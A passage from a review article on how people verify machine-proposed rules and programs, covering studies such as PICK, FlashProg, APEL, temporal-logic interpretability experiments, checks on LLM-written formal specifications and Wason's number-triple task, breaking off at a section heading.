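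Prasad and colleagues also tested linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "the red light is on at exactly one moment". Fifty participants, who did not need to know the notation, judged diagrams of red, green and blue lights changing over time. They reached the right formula in 56% of attempts. In two earlier studies, people trained in the notation wrote correct formulas for the same problems in 43% and 44% of attempts. Nearly all the advantage came from the problem about exactly one moment. On "whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later", the fifty participants did worse than both trained groups, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment compares judging cases with writing a rule, so it does not show how well people would have chosen from a list of rules.

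PICK users also made more decisions. On the three light problems, those who reached the right formula made a median of 8, 14 and 16 judgements, whereas a person with a list makes one choice. Prasad and colleagues could not compare the time taken, because Prolific does not show whether people took breaks. The studies show that judging a series of well-chosen cases can work better than choosing once among rules, but not which takes less effort.

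### FlashProg: browsing programs or answering questions

FlashProg extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few examples, such as the names in a list of publications, and the tool finds programs that would highlight the rest. As many as 10³⁰ programs may fit the examples. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, gave 29 people three versions of the tool:

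- The basic version let users highlight more examples and mark errors.
- Another version added a program viewer, which described the current program in English and offered up to five alternatives for each of its parts. Users could preview the effect of an alternative in the file before choosing it.
- The remaining version added questions about passages on which the likely programs disagreed. It might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing.

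Every participant extracted data from the same three files (a list of banks, Amazon search results for "chair" and a biology log) and used a different version for each file. Their programming experience ranged from none to almost 20 years. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 places in the files where mistakes were likely.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with the program viewer, although that evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). Errors did not differ significantly between the questions and the viewer, and the time people took did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

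The main difference was in what people chose to use. When the questions were available, 27 of the 29 participants used them. Only 13 used the program viewer, and nine of those 13 did not report using the list of alternatives. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness on average and the viewer 4.2, with 15 people rating the questions higher and four the viewer. So some of the viewer's apparent benefit may have had little to do with reading programs. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the viewer open may have looked at the screen for longer and noticed more errors.

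To use the viewer, people had to notice that something was wrong, find the faulty part of the program and choose a replacement. The questions directed them to a doubtful passage. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, add that even programmers gain little confidence in a program by inspecting it. The program may be hard to read, and users also worry that the data contains unusual cases they have not seen. Better wording would make the program easier to read, but would not help users identify which unusual cases to consider.

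More than 50 other people started the study but left before the end. The error counts include any tasks they finished, but the ratings come only from people who completed everything. People who disliked the tool may have been more likely to leave, which would make the ratings too favourable.

### Why the results differ

The studies use the words "case" and "rule" for quite different things. What people actually saw and did explains much of the conflict:

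| Format | What people saw | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates questions | A short description of a situation and a few outcomes | Choose an outcome |
| Labels in the Socrates study | A whole table, JSON object or photograph | Write or mark the complete result |
| PICK cases | Two short strings, requests or diagrams | Accept or reject each one |
| Rules in the PICK studies | About four complete rules in formal notation | Choose a rule |
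| FlashProg questions | A doubtful passage in the user's own file | Choose what to highlight |
| FlashProg programs | A complete program in English | Find the fault and choose a replacement |

In all three studies, people gave better answers in, or made more use of, the format that pointed out a specific difference between the candidates and supplied the possible answers. A Socrates question also resembles a question about a single case. When Alice says which of three imaginary people should stay sharp, she is in effect labelling one very simple photograph, without reading any rule for blurring faces. The success of Socrates therefore supports using short, focused questions with ready-made answers, but it provides little evidence about how well people judge complete rules.

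The results may conflict because Socrates used plain English, while the rules in the PICK studies were in formal notation. Help with reading code does seem to matter. In *XSearch* (2026), developers chose among five pieces of code, only one of which matched a request. Some also saw highlights that linked parts of the request to parts of the code. One group with these highlights chose correctly 85% of the time, more often than experts who saw only the code.

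A program described in plain English can still be hard to judge. In an example by Mayer and colleagues, the correct FlashProg program for finding a list of authors reads "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". The reader has to work out what the program would do to a particular line. Socrates computes the result in advance and describes only that. Whether people see the program or its result may matter more than whether the program is shown in English or code.

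Another partial explanation is that choosing an answer is easier than constructing one. The students in the Socrates study made many mistakes while working out results. One forgot that an object without an identification number should still appear in the output with an empty value. But the difficulty of construction doesn't explain why the students got 86.7% of tables right when they had to type them out in full, and only about 58% right in photographs, where they just had to select objects.

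The photographs were crowded, and the tool's object detector sometimes missed objects. In one task, students had to find bicycles below people, and the only correct object was a partly hidden bicycle in the background. The detector had missed two other bicycles. One student selected nothing, and another selected the wrong objects. Much of the advantage of multiple choice on image tasks may therefore come from replacing a difficult photograph with a description of a simple one.

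Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, describe APEL, a system that helps people without programming skills choose among database queries. APEL generates a tiny database on which the candidate queries give different results, and the person labels it by answering a simple multiple-choice question about which result is right. For example, two candidates for "find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets" look almost identical. APEL can show a database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat. The wrong query returns "Alice", because the name appears among both dog owners and cat owners. The right query returns nobody, because neither Alice has both pets.

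APEL limits each database to 30 records. In simulations with perfect answers, it reached 91% accuracy using databases with about ten records in total for each request. It reached 86% using the original sample databases, which averaged 33,295 records, so the small databases separated the candidates better and were also easier to read.

Zhong and colleagues then recruited 11 students who had no experience with the query language. The students chose the correct result 72% of the time, well below the 88.5% for Socrates, though the tasks and participants were different. Some questions were still laborious; one required adding 170,115 and 50,456. APEL compensated by asking two or three people about most requests and by weighting the candidates instead of eliminating them. The final query was right for 75% of 240 requests, up from 59% for the language model's first choice. Database experts who had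 written queries for the same requests also reached 75%.

The size of the cases people must judge also limits PICK. Prasad and colleagues did not apply it to database queries, partly because a person can judge a query's result only by checking it against the tables it came from. By contrast, a person can judge a string such as "aba" on its own, and a request to a computer system stays short even if the policy that governs it runs to hundreds of lines.

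None of these studies varied language, answer format and size separately. A direct test would compare four kinds of question about the same candidates: a described behaviour, a multiple-choice label for a simple case, a written label for the same case, and a choice among complete rules in plain English. So far, the evidence supports asking people about small situations with ready-made answers, whether the system presents them as cases or as behaviours.

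The percentages from Socrates and PICK are also closer than they look. Socrates users answered 88.5% of individual questions correctly, which would mean getting every answer right in about 61% of tasks with four questions. PICK's figures are for complete tasks and range from 58% to 84% for regular expressions and policies.

### When the right rule is missing

The simulations of Socrates always included the right program among the candidates, and Socrates's guarantee of success depends on this. Real candidate sets are less complete. In the study with students, APEL's candidates included a correct query for only 88% of the requests, and for only 69% of the hardest ones. When the candidates did not include a correct query, no answer to any question could have led to one.

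Offering "none of the above" does not always solve this. In Alice's question, that option stands for all the candidates whose results are not listed, such as those that would keep only Person X sharp. If Alice chooses it because no candidate does what she wants, Socrates keeps this group and continues as if one of its members were right. FlashProg's "nothing" instead means that neither highlighted passage belongs in the result. FlashProg builds each question from only a few likely alternatives, so the right answer may be absent, but the user can then highlight the correct passage directly.

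To detect that the right rule is missing from its candidates, a system needs to offer a reply such as "my rule does something else" and ask about a situation in which that reply would be true. Suppose again that the user wants to delete only old newsletters, which the two labels in the earlier example failed to reveal. The assistant could describe four emails, each with exactly one of the features (old, from a mailing list, unopened, without an attachment), and ask which one to delete. Each of the four candidate rules deletes a different one. The user wants to keep them all, so the answer "none of these" would show that the right rule is missing. Offering that reply for an email with all four features would not help, because every candidate rule and the intended rule would delete it.

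People may choose a wrong rule even when they can reject every rule. In the PICK study's date problem, the goal was to match valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy, and none of the four candidates was right. Of the 50 people with the list, only 13 said that no rule was correct. Nineteen chose a rule that mixed up the lengths of the months, rejecting January 31 and accepting April 31. Another 13 chose one of two other wrong rules, and five were unsure. The patterns were long, and Prasad and colleagues suspect that many people guessed. Affirmation bias, the tendency to approve what one is shown, may also have contributed.

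In the groups that judged cases, 70% and 66% of participants correctly eliminated every candidate. A date such as April 31 makes the fault obvious, and the user never has to decide that a whole list of plausible rules is wrong. But these figures probably overstate how well people recognise that the correct rule is missing, because anyone who eliminates every candidate through careless mistakes also counts as successful on the date problem. In the policy study, where a correct candidate was always present, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate as people given the list.

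Prasad and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of failure. A user with no candidates left knows there is a problem, whereas a user who picks a slightly wrong policy may discover it only after the policy has let the wrong person in. PICK also makes it easier to try again. The user can correct earlier judgements, which may bring back an eliminated candidate, or rewrite the description. If the user rewrites the description, PICK automatically applies all the earlier judgements to the new candidates.

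### Applying a given rule and deciding what one wants

Participants in all these experiments received the intended rule in advance. Barnaby and colleagues gave the students a written description, and Mayer and colleagues showed a sample of the desired table. The instructions in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (2026), the published materials for the PICK studies, told participants to follow the stated rule and not their own intuition. The results therefore measure how accurately people communicate a rule they have been given, not how well they discover what they want.

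This could make the results either too pessimistic or too optimistic. A person who misunderstands the researchers' description will make mistakes that the rule's author would not. On the other hand, the author may not have decided what should happen in unusual cases. One request in APEL's study was "Count the number of friends Kyle has", and the database contained two students called Kyle. Some participants spent a long time guessing what the request meant. Its author could have settled the matter, but might never have thought about it.

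Prasad and colleagues give the example of a rule that recognises the countries of North America, for which users must decide whether to include the Caribbean. A question about Jamaica can make users notice this decision, but they may then answer one way for Jamaica and another for Trinidad. In PICK, such answers may eliminate every candidate, and users then at least learn that their own idea of the rule may be inconsistent. With a multiple-choice question about the whole Caribbean, users would decide only once, but they might not think of the countries that would have changed their minds.

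*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. In its study, 25 people answered questions about buying a sweater, and only seven said they knew a lot about sweaters. Those who were unsure about a question could see either examples or a technical explanation before answering. They had to decide at once which kind of help they needed, whereas a real shopper might look at several examples and only then realise an explanation would be more useful.

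## Experiments on reading and approving a single rule

A person answering an equivalence query sees one proposed rule and must decide whether it is right before looking for a counterexample. Researchers have tested this decision on its own, mostly with rules for robots in simple games, where each rule has an objectively correct verdict.

### Rules for a game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid the red team's stationary robots. Each rule limited what the blue team could do without fixing a route, so many plans could satisfy it. A rule was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game.

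Each participant judged 30 of 60 combinations of a rule and a starting position, choosing one of three answers: the rule always leads to a win, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They had first practised on each format with feedback.

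On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 answers right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors came from affirmation bias. Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid rules, by 0.82 standard deviations, but more wrong answers than right ones on rules that allowed the blue team to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because participants who rejected a faulty rule for the wrong reason were also marked wrong.

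Participants preferred the English text, but neither the format nor the length or nesting of the rule significantly affected their accuracy. People who knew more about formal logic did slightly better. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with it were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so asking people how sure they were would have barely helped to identify the mistaken approvals.

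These results contradict the common assumption that rules in temporal logic are interpretable. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such rules as interpretable, and none had tested this with people.

### How a reader misses the failing case

Suppose a robot starts at home and has 30 steps to fetch the flag and bring it back. In STL, F[0,30] means "at some time in the first 30 steps" and G[0,30] means "at all times in the first 30 steps". A system proposes this rule:

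F[0,30](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home) ∧ G[0,30](more than one square from every red robot)

In English, it has three conditions:

- At some time in the first 30 steps, the robot is at the flag.
- At some time in the first 30 steps, the robot is at home.
- At all times in the first 30 steps, the robot is more than one square from every red robot.

The robot starts at home, so it satisfies the second condition before it moves. It can then walk to the flag and stay there, which satisfies the rule but loses the game. A reader is likely to picture the robot walking to the flag and back by a safe route instead. That plan also satisfies all three conditions, and it wins, so the rule looks right.

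A correct rule would replace the first two conditions with F[0,15](at the flag ∧ F[0,15](at home)), which requires the robot to reach the flag within 15 steps and then be at home at some point in the next 15.

The English version has the same fault as the formula, and the fault may be harder to see in English because readers easily supply a "then" between the first two conditions. This may be why translation did not help the participants. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Such a plan shows only that the rule permits a win. To check the rule, the reader has to look for a losing plan that satisfies it.

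### Drawing plans before answering

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first work out some of the behaviour a rule allows. In the study's game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

A control group only read the rules. Two other groups had to draw plans on the grid before answering. They had to draw three winning plans that satisfied a rule to approve it, or one losing plan that satisfied it to reject it. For one of these groups, a program checked each plan and accepted only those that satisfied the rule.

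| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and did not differ significantly among the three groups. Drawing plans took significantly longer. These figures exclude eight people who gave up.

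Some participants did not understand the rules well enough to draw plans that satisfied them. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the rule. But people who understood a rule could still approve it wrongly. When a rule was faulty, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that satisfied it. In the flag example, a person could draw three different routes to the flag and back, pass every check, and never think of the robot that stays at the flag. One participant used a better strategy and imagined that the robot wanted to be caught, then asked whether the rule would prevent that.

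The rise from 45% in the first study to 65% in the second is smaller than it looks, because the second study offered only two answers. If people guessed evenly among the answers when they did not know, then they knew the answer about 18% of the time in the first study and 30% in the second. The rules in the second study were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49.

The second study did not reproduce the affirmation bias: whether a rule was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. This may be partly because the scoring was simpler, and participants no longer had to say why a rule was wrong. Even without a bias, 65% accuracy is low for a learner that stops at the first approval. If a reviewer detects each faulty rule with an independent 65% chance, the chance of rejecting five in a row is about 12%.

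### Misreadings by people who know the notation

Most people in these two studies were new to temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had learned linear temporal logic, the notation that PICK's users avoided by judging diagrams of coloured lights. The project began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing the notation and the audience did not notice, even though some of them knew the notation.

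The participants included students in a university logic course and researchers who had used the notation before. The table shows how often they made mistakes when translating formulas into English and English into formulas.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula from English | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

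The 57 students also judged whether particular sequences of lights satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found misconceptions in 64 of the 513 judgements (12%). The students had the least trouble with these single cases, although the three tasks are not strictly comparable because people can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly.

Several misreadings were common:

- "Red until green" means that red stays on until green comes on, and that green does come on eventually. About half of the 57 students thought that red could stay on forever.
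- Some people also thought that red must go off when green comes on. The formula allows both lights to be on.
- A formula without "always" applies only to the first moment. "If red is on, red is on three steps later" says nothing about a red light that first comes on at step five. Four researchers misread this formula as applying at every moment.

Omitting "always" was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the author will approve the faulty formula, because both think it means what the author intended. Everyday words do not prevent such errors. One version of the notation used "after" for "in the next state", which confused students, so Greenman and colleagues changed it to "next_state".

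Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about sequences and found signs of affirmation bias in them too. People generally gave more right answers than wrong ones, but in one round this difference was not significant for sequences that broke the formula. Asking about single cases may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

### Finding errors in models and explanations

People can miss a fault even when they understand the rule and have the failing case in front of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, which added up a fixed amount for each feature of the apartment. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

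One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. They did not seem to be generally confused about the model, since those who saw a version with only two features were the best at predicting its output. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

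The other two experiments suggest why. When people estimated each price before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra information had probably distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Participants corrected individual estimates and did not have to approve the model, but the note served the same purpose as a well-chosen distinguishing case.

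A neural network has no short formula to read, so people often rely on explanations of its predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some classifiers relied on a misleading signal that the researchers had added to the training images. Half the groups learned that such signals might be present. The table shows the median recommendation for the faulty classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

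| Explanation | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only the group that knew what to look for and could see a score for it rejected the faulty classifiers. The highlights could also raise false alarms. In tests on X-rays, they often marked a hospital's tag even when the classifier did not rely on the tag.

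The DivDis researchers also knew what to look for when they used highlights to tell their two heads apart, so their demonstration is weak evidence that other users could do the same. Users might still notice something when comparing two heads side by side that they would overlook in one head alone, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanations. It proposes a way to measure whether an explanation contains evidence of an unknown signal, but people may still fail to act on that evidence.

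### Expert review and machine-written rules

Reviewers' accuracy matters more now that language models write many formal rules and, according to studies from 2026, often get them wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.5, on programs that contained bugs. The models wrote specifications, which are formal rules for what a program should do, and only about a quarter were correct. If a reviewer judged these specifications with 65% accuracy, on right and wrong ones alike, then by Iyengar's formula only about 38% of the ones they approved would be correct.

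An expert with a strict procedure may do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author compared 300 formal programming problems with their English descriptions, part by part and without help from a model. The reviewer found 21 confirmed errors, and a formal proof exposed one more. The reviewer could record an error only with a test case that demonstrated it and a corrected version that passed the tests. This requirement rules out vague objections and makes the reviewer think about specific cases.

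Nobody knows how many errors both the review and the proofs missed, so the result does not mean that the reviewer found 21 out of every 22 errors. The reviewer found errors in 9.7% of the easy problems and 5.5% of the hard ones. The hard problems may have contained fewer errors, or their errors may have been harder to find.

Readers' ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well specifications captured what programs were meant to do, and they did not rate machine-written specifications significantly differently from the reference versions. The machine-written ones may have been just as good, or the students may have missed their flaws.

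### Marking the wrong part of a rule

A reviewer may notice that part of a rule is wrong but be unable to think of a counterexample. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a tool that lets the user point out the faulty part instead. Suppose a user wants a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text. The user gives one example, in which the right pair also happens to come last, and the tool proposes a program that returns the last two letters.

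In an ordinary equivalence query, the user would have to give another example, such as "cababc", for which the answer is "ab". With the new tool, the user can instead mark the step "take the last two letters" as one that should never appear, which eliminates every program that contains it. The user can also mark steps to keep, or fix the beginning of the program.

Peleg and colleagues prove that examples cannot always convey this information. No number of examples can rule out the step "reverse the list", because a program can reverse a list twice and still give the right results. The extra reversals matter to a user who wants a short, readable program, but they do not affect its output.

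The researchers then divided 32 developers into three groups. One could only give examples, one could only mark parts, and one could do both. Each reply was quicker with marking, and on one task the median time per round was 60 seconds with marks alone, compared with 132 seconds with examples. But marking took an average of 12 rounds instead of 2.5, and the total time did not differ significantly on any task. A well-chosen example carries more information than a mark. When an expert gave the best possible replies to 14 problems, examples alone never needed more rounds than marks alone.

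The study also measured false acceptance. Over three tasks, the groups accepted the following numbers of programs:

| Feedback | Programs accepted | Wrong programs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 32 | 4 (13%) |
| Marked parts only | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Both | 29 | 5 (17%) |

These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but Peleg and colleagues offer a plausible reason for one. The tool showed what each step of a program did to every example the user had supplied. Developers who only marked parts of the program saw it run on the initial example alone, so they had less information when deciding whether to accept it. A counterexample therefore also helps the person judge the next proposal, because it stays on the screen.

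Marking parts is also risky because, if a user bans a step that the right program needs, the tool eliminates that program, just as it would after a wrong label.

### Comparing two versions of a rule

A program can also reduce false acceptances by rejecting doubtful rules before a person sees them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, have a language model formalise the same English task in two notations. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about formulas, proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

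Comparing several attempts in one notation is less reliable, because the model often repeats its mistakes. In one task, the correct answer is the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications for this task, and five were correct. Eight others shared an error that allowed the answer −1 for every list, so voting would select the wrong specification.

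Dai and colleagues therefore build a new pair of notations for each task:

1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard notation.
2. A program cuts these into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two new notations. It cuts each specification differently for each notation, so that the same formula has a different structure in the two.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each notation, and the solver looks for a matching pair.

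Because the structures differ, the model cannot simply copy a faulty formula from one notation into the other. The table shows the percentage of accepted specifications that allowed every correct output in the tests and rejected every faulty program.

| Model and tasks | No check | Vote | Back-translation | Two notations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, basic tasks | 18% | 36% | 24% | 44% |
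| GPT-5.4 mini, competition tasks | 9% | 26% | 11% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning, basic tasks | 42% | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning, competition tasks | 28% | 58% | 41% | 64% |

In back-translation, a model translates the specification into English and then back into a formula, and the system keeps the specification if the two formulas are equivalent. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) uses a related check without the translation back into a formula. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and another decides whether the translation and the requirement describe the same guarantee.

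The two notations gave the best results in three of the four rows, but many accepted specifications were still wrong. The method reduced shared errors only moderately. On the basic tasks, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25.2% of the time when both used the standard notation, and 21.9% of the time when they used different notations. On the competition tasks, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Most wrong acceptances occurred when none of the first ten specifications was right.

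The method also leaves most tasks unresolved. It accepted a specification for 30% of the basic tasks and 9% of the competition tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Leaving many of these tasks unresolved was justified, because the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the basic tasks and 13% of the competition tasks. For the other tasks, any specification a method accepted was likely to be wrong.

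Dai and colleagues describe a case in which this method would give a person something easier to judge than a formula, though they did not test whether people make fewer errors with it. One task asks whether a second word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside a first word. The description doesn't cover an empty second word. Thirteen of the 22 valid specifications in the standard notation returned "true" for it and only two agreed on "false", so a vote would have hidden the omission. All ten specifications in one of the new notations returned "true", while eight of the ten in the other returned "false". The system could then ask the user what the answer should be for "abc" and an empty word.

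## Experiments on finding counterexamples

Someone who rejects a proposed rule in an equivalence query must also give a case on which the rule fails. In the example of the rotated words, a program found the doubtful case, but usually the person has to think of one. Angluin proved that a learner may make very little progress if the teacher only says "no", so it matters how well people find counterexamples. The best-known evidence comes from a number puzzle nearly thirty years older than Angluin's theory.

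### The number-triple task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and learned whether each set fitted. The students were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they were told so and could continue, for up to 45 minutes.

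The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "numbers that go up by two", and one announced nothing. Nine of the 22 later announced at least one more wrong rule.

Suppose a student guesses "up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. The answer is "yes" each time, and it would be "yes" for any other triple that goes up by two, because they all fit the real rule, which is increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the guess but fits the real rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can show that the guess is too narrow. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help, because it breaks both the guess and the real rule.

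The six successful students averaged eight triples before their announcement, and the other 22 averaged fewer than four. The ratio of triples that conflicted with the students' written reasons to triples that agreed with those reasons was about 1.8 for the successful students and about 0.24 for the others.

Some students held on to a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In just over half of these cases, the next triple they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first announced "an ascending series with regular steps" and then, without testing any triples in between, gave a long description of how to choose each number that amounted to the same rule.

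The puzzle may have encouraged these mistakes. Wason acknowledged that students were familiar with number-series problems that have a single right answer, and might have thought "increasing order" too trivial to consider. A single rejection often changed their approach. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten then announced the correct one, and the other three announced no more rules.

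Unlike these students, an email user already has a rule in mind, but the user can make the same mistake when checking a proposal. Suppose the user wants to delete all old emails, and the assistant proposes to delete only old newsletters. If the user checks only the emails the assistant would delete, they will find no errors, because the errors are among the emails it would keep, such as old personal ones.

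### When it makes sense to test the expected cases

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. People who use it examine cases that fit their guess, or cases they already know have the property in question. Klayman and Ha argue that this is often a sensible way to find errors, and that the number task was unusual in making it fail.

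Whether it works depends on how the guess and the true rule overlap. The table shows this for the guess "up by two":

| True rule | How the guess relates to it | Can a triple that fits the guess expose it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Never | Yes: 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Yes: 1, 3, 5 | Yes: 4, 6, 2 |
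| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes: 1, 3, 5 | Never |
| Decreasing numbers | No overlap | Always | Yes: 6, 4, 2 |
| Up by two | Identical | Never | Never |

The students faced the situation in the top row. (The starting example of 2, 4, 6 ruled out the fourth.) In practice, people rarely know which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the property is and how many cases their guess covers. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and h the share that fit the guess. Let z⁺ be the error rate among cases that fit the guess, and z⁻ the error rate among cases that don't. Then

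h × z⁺ − (1 − h) × z⁻ = h − t.

If the guess covers about the right number of cases, h is about equal to t, and z⁺ is about (1 − t)/t times z⁻. Positive tests therefore find errors more often than negative tests when the property applies to fewer than half of all cases.

For example, suppose an inbox contains 1,000 emails and the user wants to delete 100 of them. The assistant's rule also deletes 100, but the user wants only 80 of those deleted, so the rule wrongly deletes 20 emails and wrongly keeps 20. An email picked at random from those the rule deletes has a 20% chance of revealing an error, compared with about 2.2% for one picked from the 900 it keeps.

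The rule in the number task also covers a minority of triples, about a sixth. The strategy fails there because the hypothesis "up by two" covers far fewer triples than the real rule.

Which cases to check also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent applicant than about missing a good one, and who should therefore check the applicants judged competent. With a dangerous infectious disease, checking people who tested negative is more important.

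The other half of the positive test strategy starts from cases known to have the property. A user can think of an email that should be deleted and check whether the proposed rule deletes it. In the inbox example, one in five such emails is a counterexample, compared with one in 45 of the emails the rule keeps. This check finds rules that are too narrow. The students in the number task had little chance to use it because they knew only a few triples that fitted. Someone who has a rule in mind should therefore be better at finding counterexamples than those students, as long as they don't look only at the cases the proposed rule selects.

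The wording of the question can also help. In a 1980 version of the number task that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters answered "DAX" for increasing triples and "MED" for all others, instead of "yes" or "no". People did even fewer tests that they expected to fail, yet solved the puzzle much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and tested each with triples they expected to fit. An email assistant could present "emails to delete" and "emails to keep" as two rules, much as Balcan and Hanneke's method queries each list in turn.

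### Asking about one part of a rule at a time

A system can also make the search easier by asking about a smaller part of the rule. Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, imagine someone writing appointment messages in a spreadsheet. After a few messages, the spreadsheet's Flash Fill feature infers a program and writes the rest. The messages should all begin with "Hi", but the program writes "H" followed by the second letter of the recipient's first name. This works for Diane, but Robert's message would begin with "Ho".

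An ordinary equivalence query would show the manager the whole program. The tool that Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues built instead shows an abstract example, which describes what the program does to a whole class of inputs. Here it would say that, for any first name with at least two letters, the message starts with "H" and the second letter of the name. The questioning then works as follows:

1. The tool takes one concrete input and replaces as many of its characters as possible with variables. A solver checks that the resulting description is true of the program.
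2. The user either accepts this abstract example or gives an ordinary counterexample, such as the correct message for Robert.
3. After a counterexample, the tool looks for another program that fits all the user's replies. After an acceptance, it picks an input that none of the accepted abstract examples covers and repeats the process.
4. When the accepted abstract examples cover every possible input, the tool returns the program.

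By the end, the user has answered an equivalence query one part at a time. If every reply was correct, the program is correct for every input, including those the user never saw.

Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues compared this method with ordinary equivalence queries on programs that transform strings of eight bits. A solver took the user's place in both cases. On 50 programs for which the ordinary method needed at least eight examples, the ordinary method needed 10.3 on average and the new method needed 6.6. The new method needed fewer examples for 96% of these programs. Selecting programs that were hard for the ordinary method favours the new one, but the new method also needed fewer examples on an easier set, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6.

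The saving comes from the abstract examples the user accepts, because each one gives the right output for many inputs at once and lets the tool eliminate every program that behaves differently on any of them. But the user has to make more judgements. On the harder set, the solver judged about three abstract examples for each wrong program, or roughly 20 before the right program appeared, compared with about ten whole programs under the ordinary method.

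Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues consider abstract examples natural for people to read, but in their experiment a solver answered in place of human participants. The solver never accepted a wrong abstract example, whereas a person who accepted one would eliminate the intended program. The number of abstract examples the user must check varies by program. The appointment message needed two, while a program that joined letters from two names and a digit from the meeting time needed an average of 6.6. A program that multiplies two digits would need many separate entries, such as 9 × 2 = 18 and 9 × 3 = 27, and asking about these would be no better than asking about single cases.

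### Choosing from generated cases

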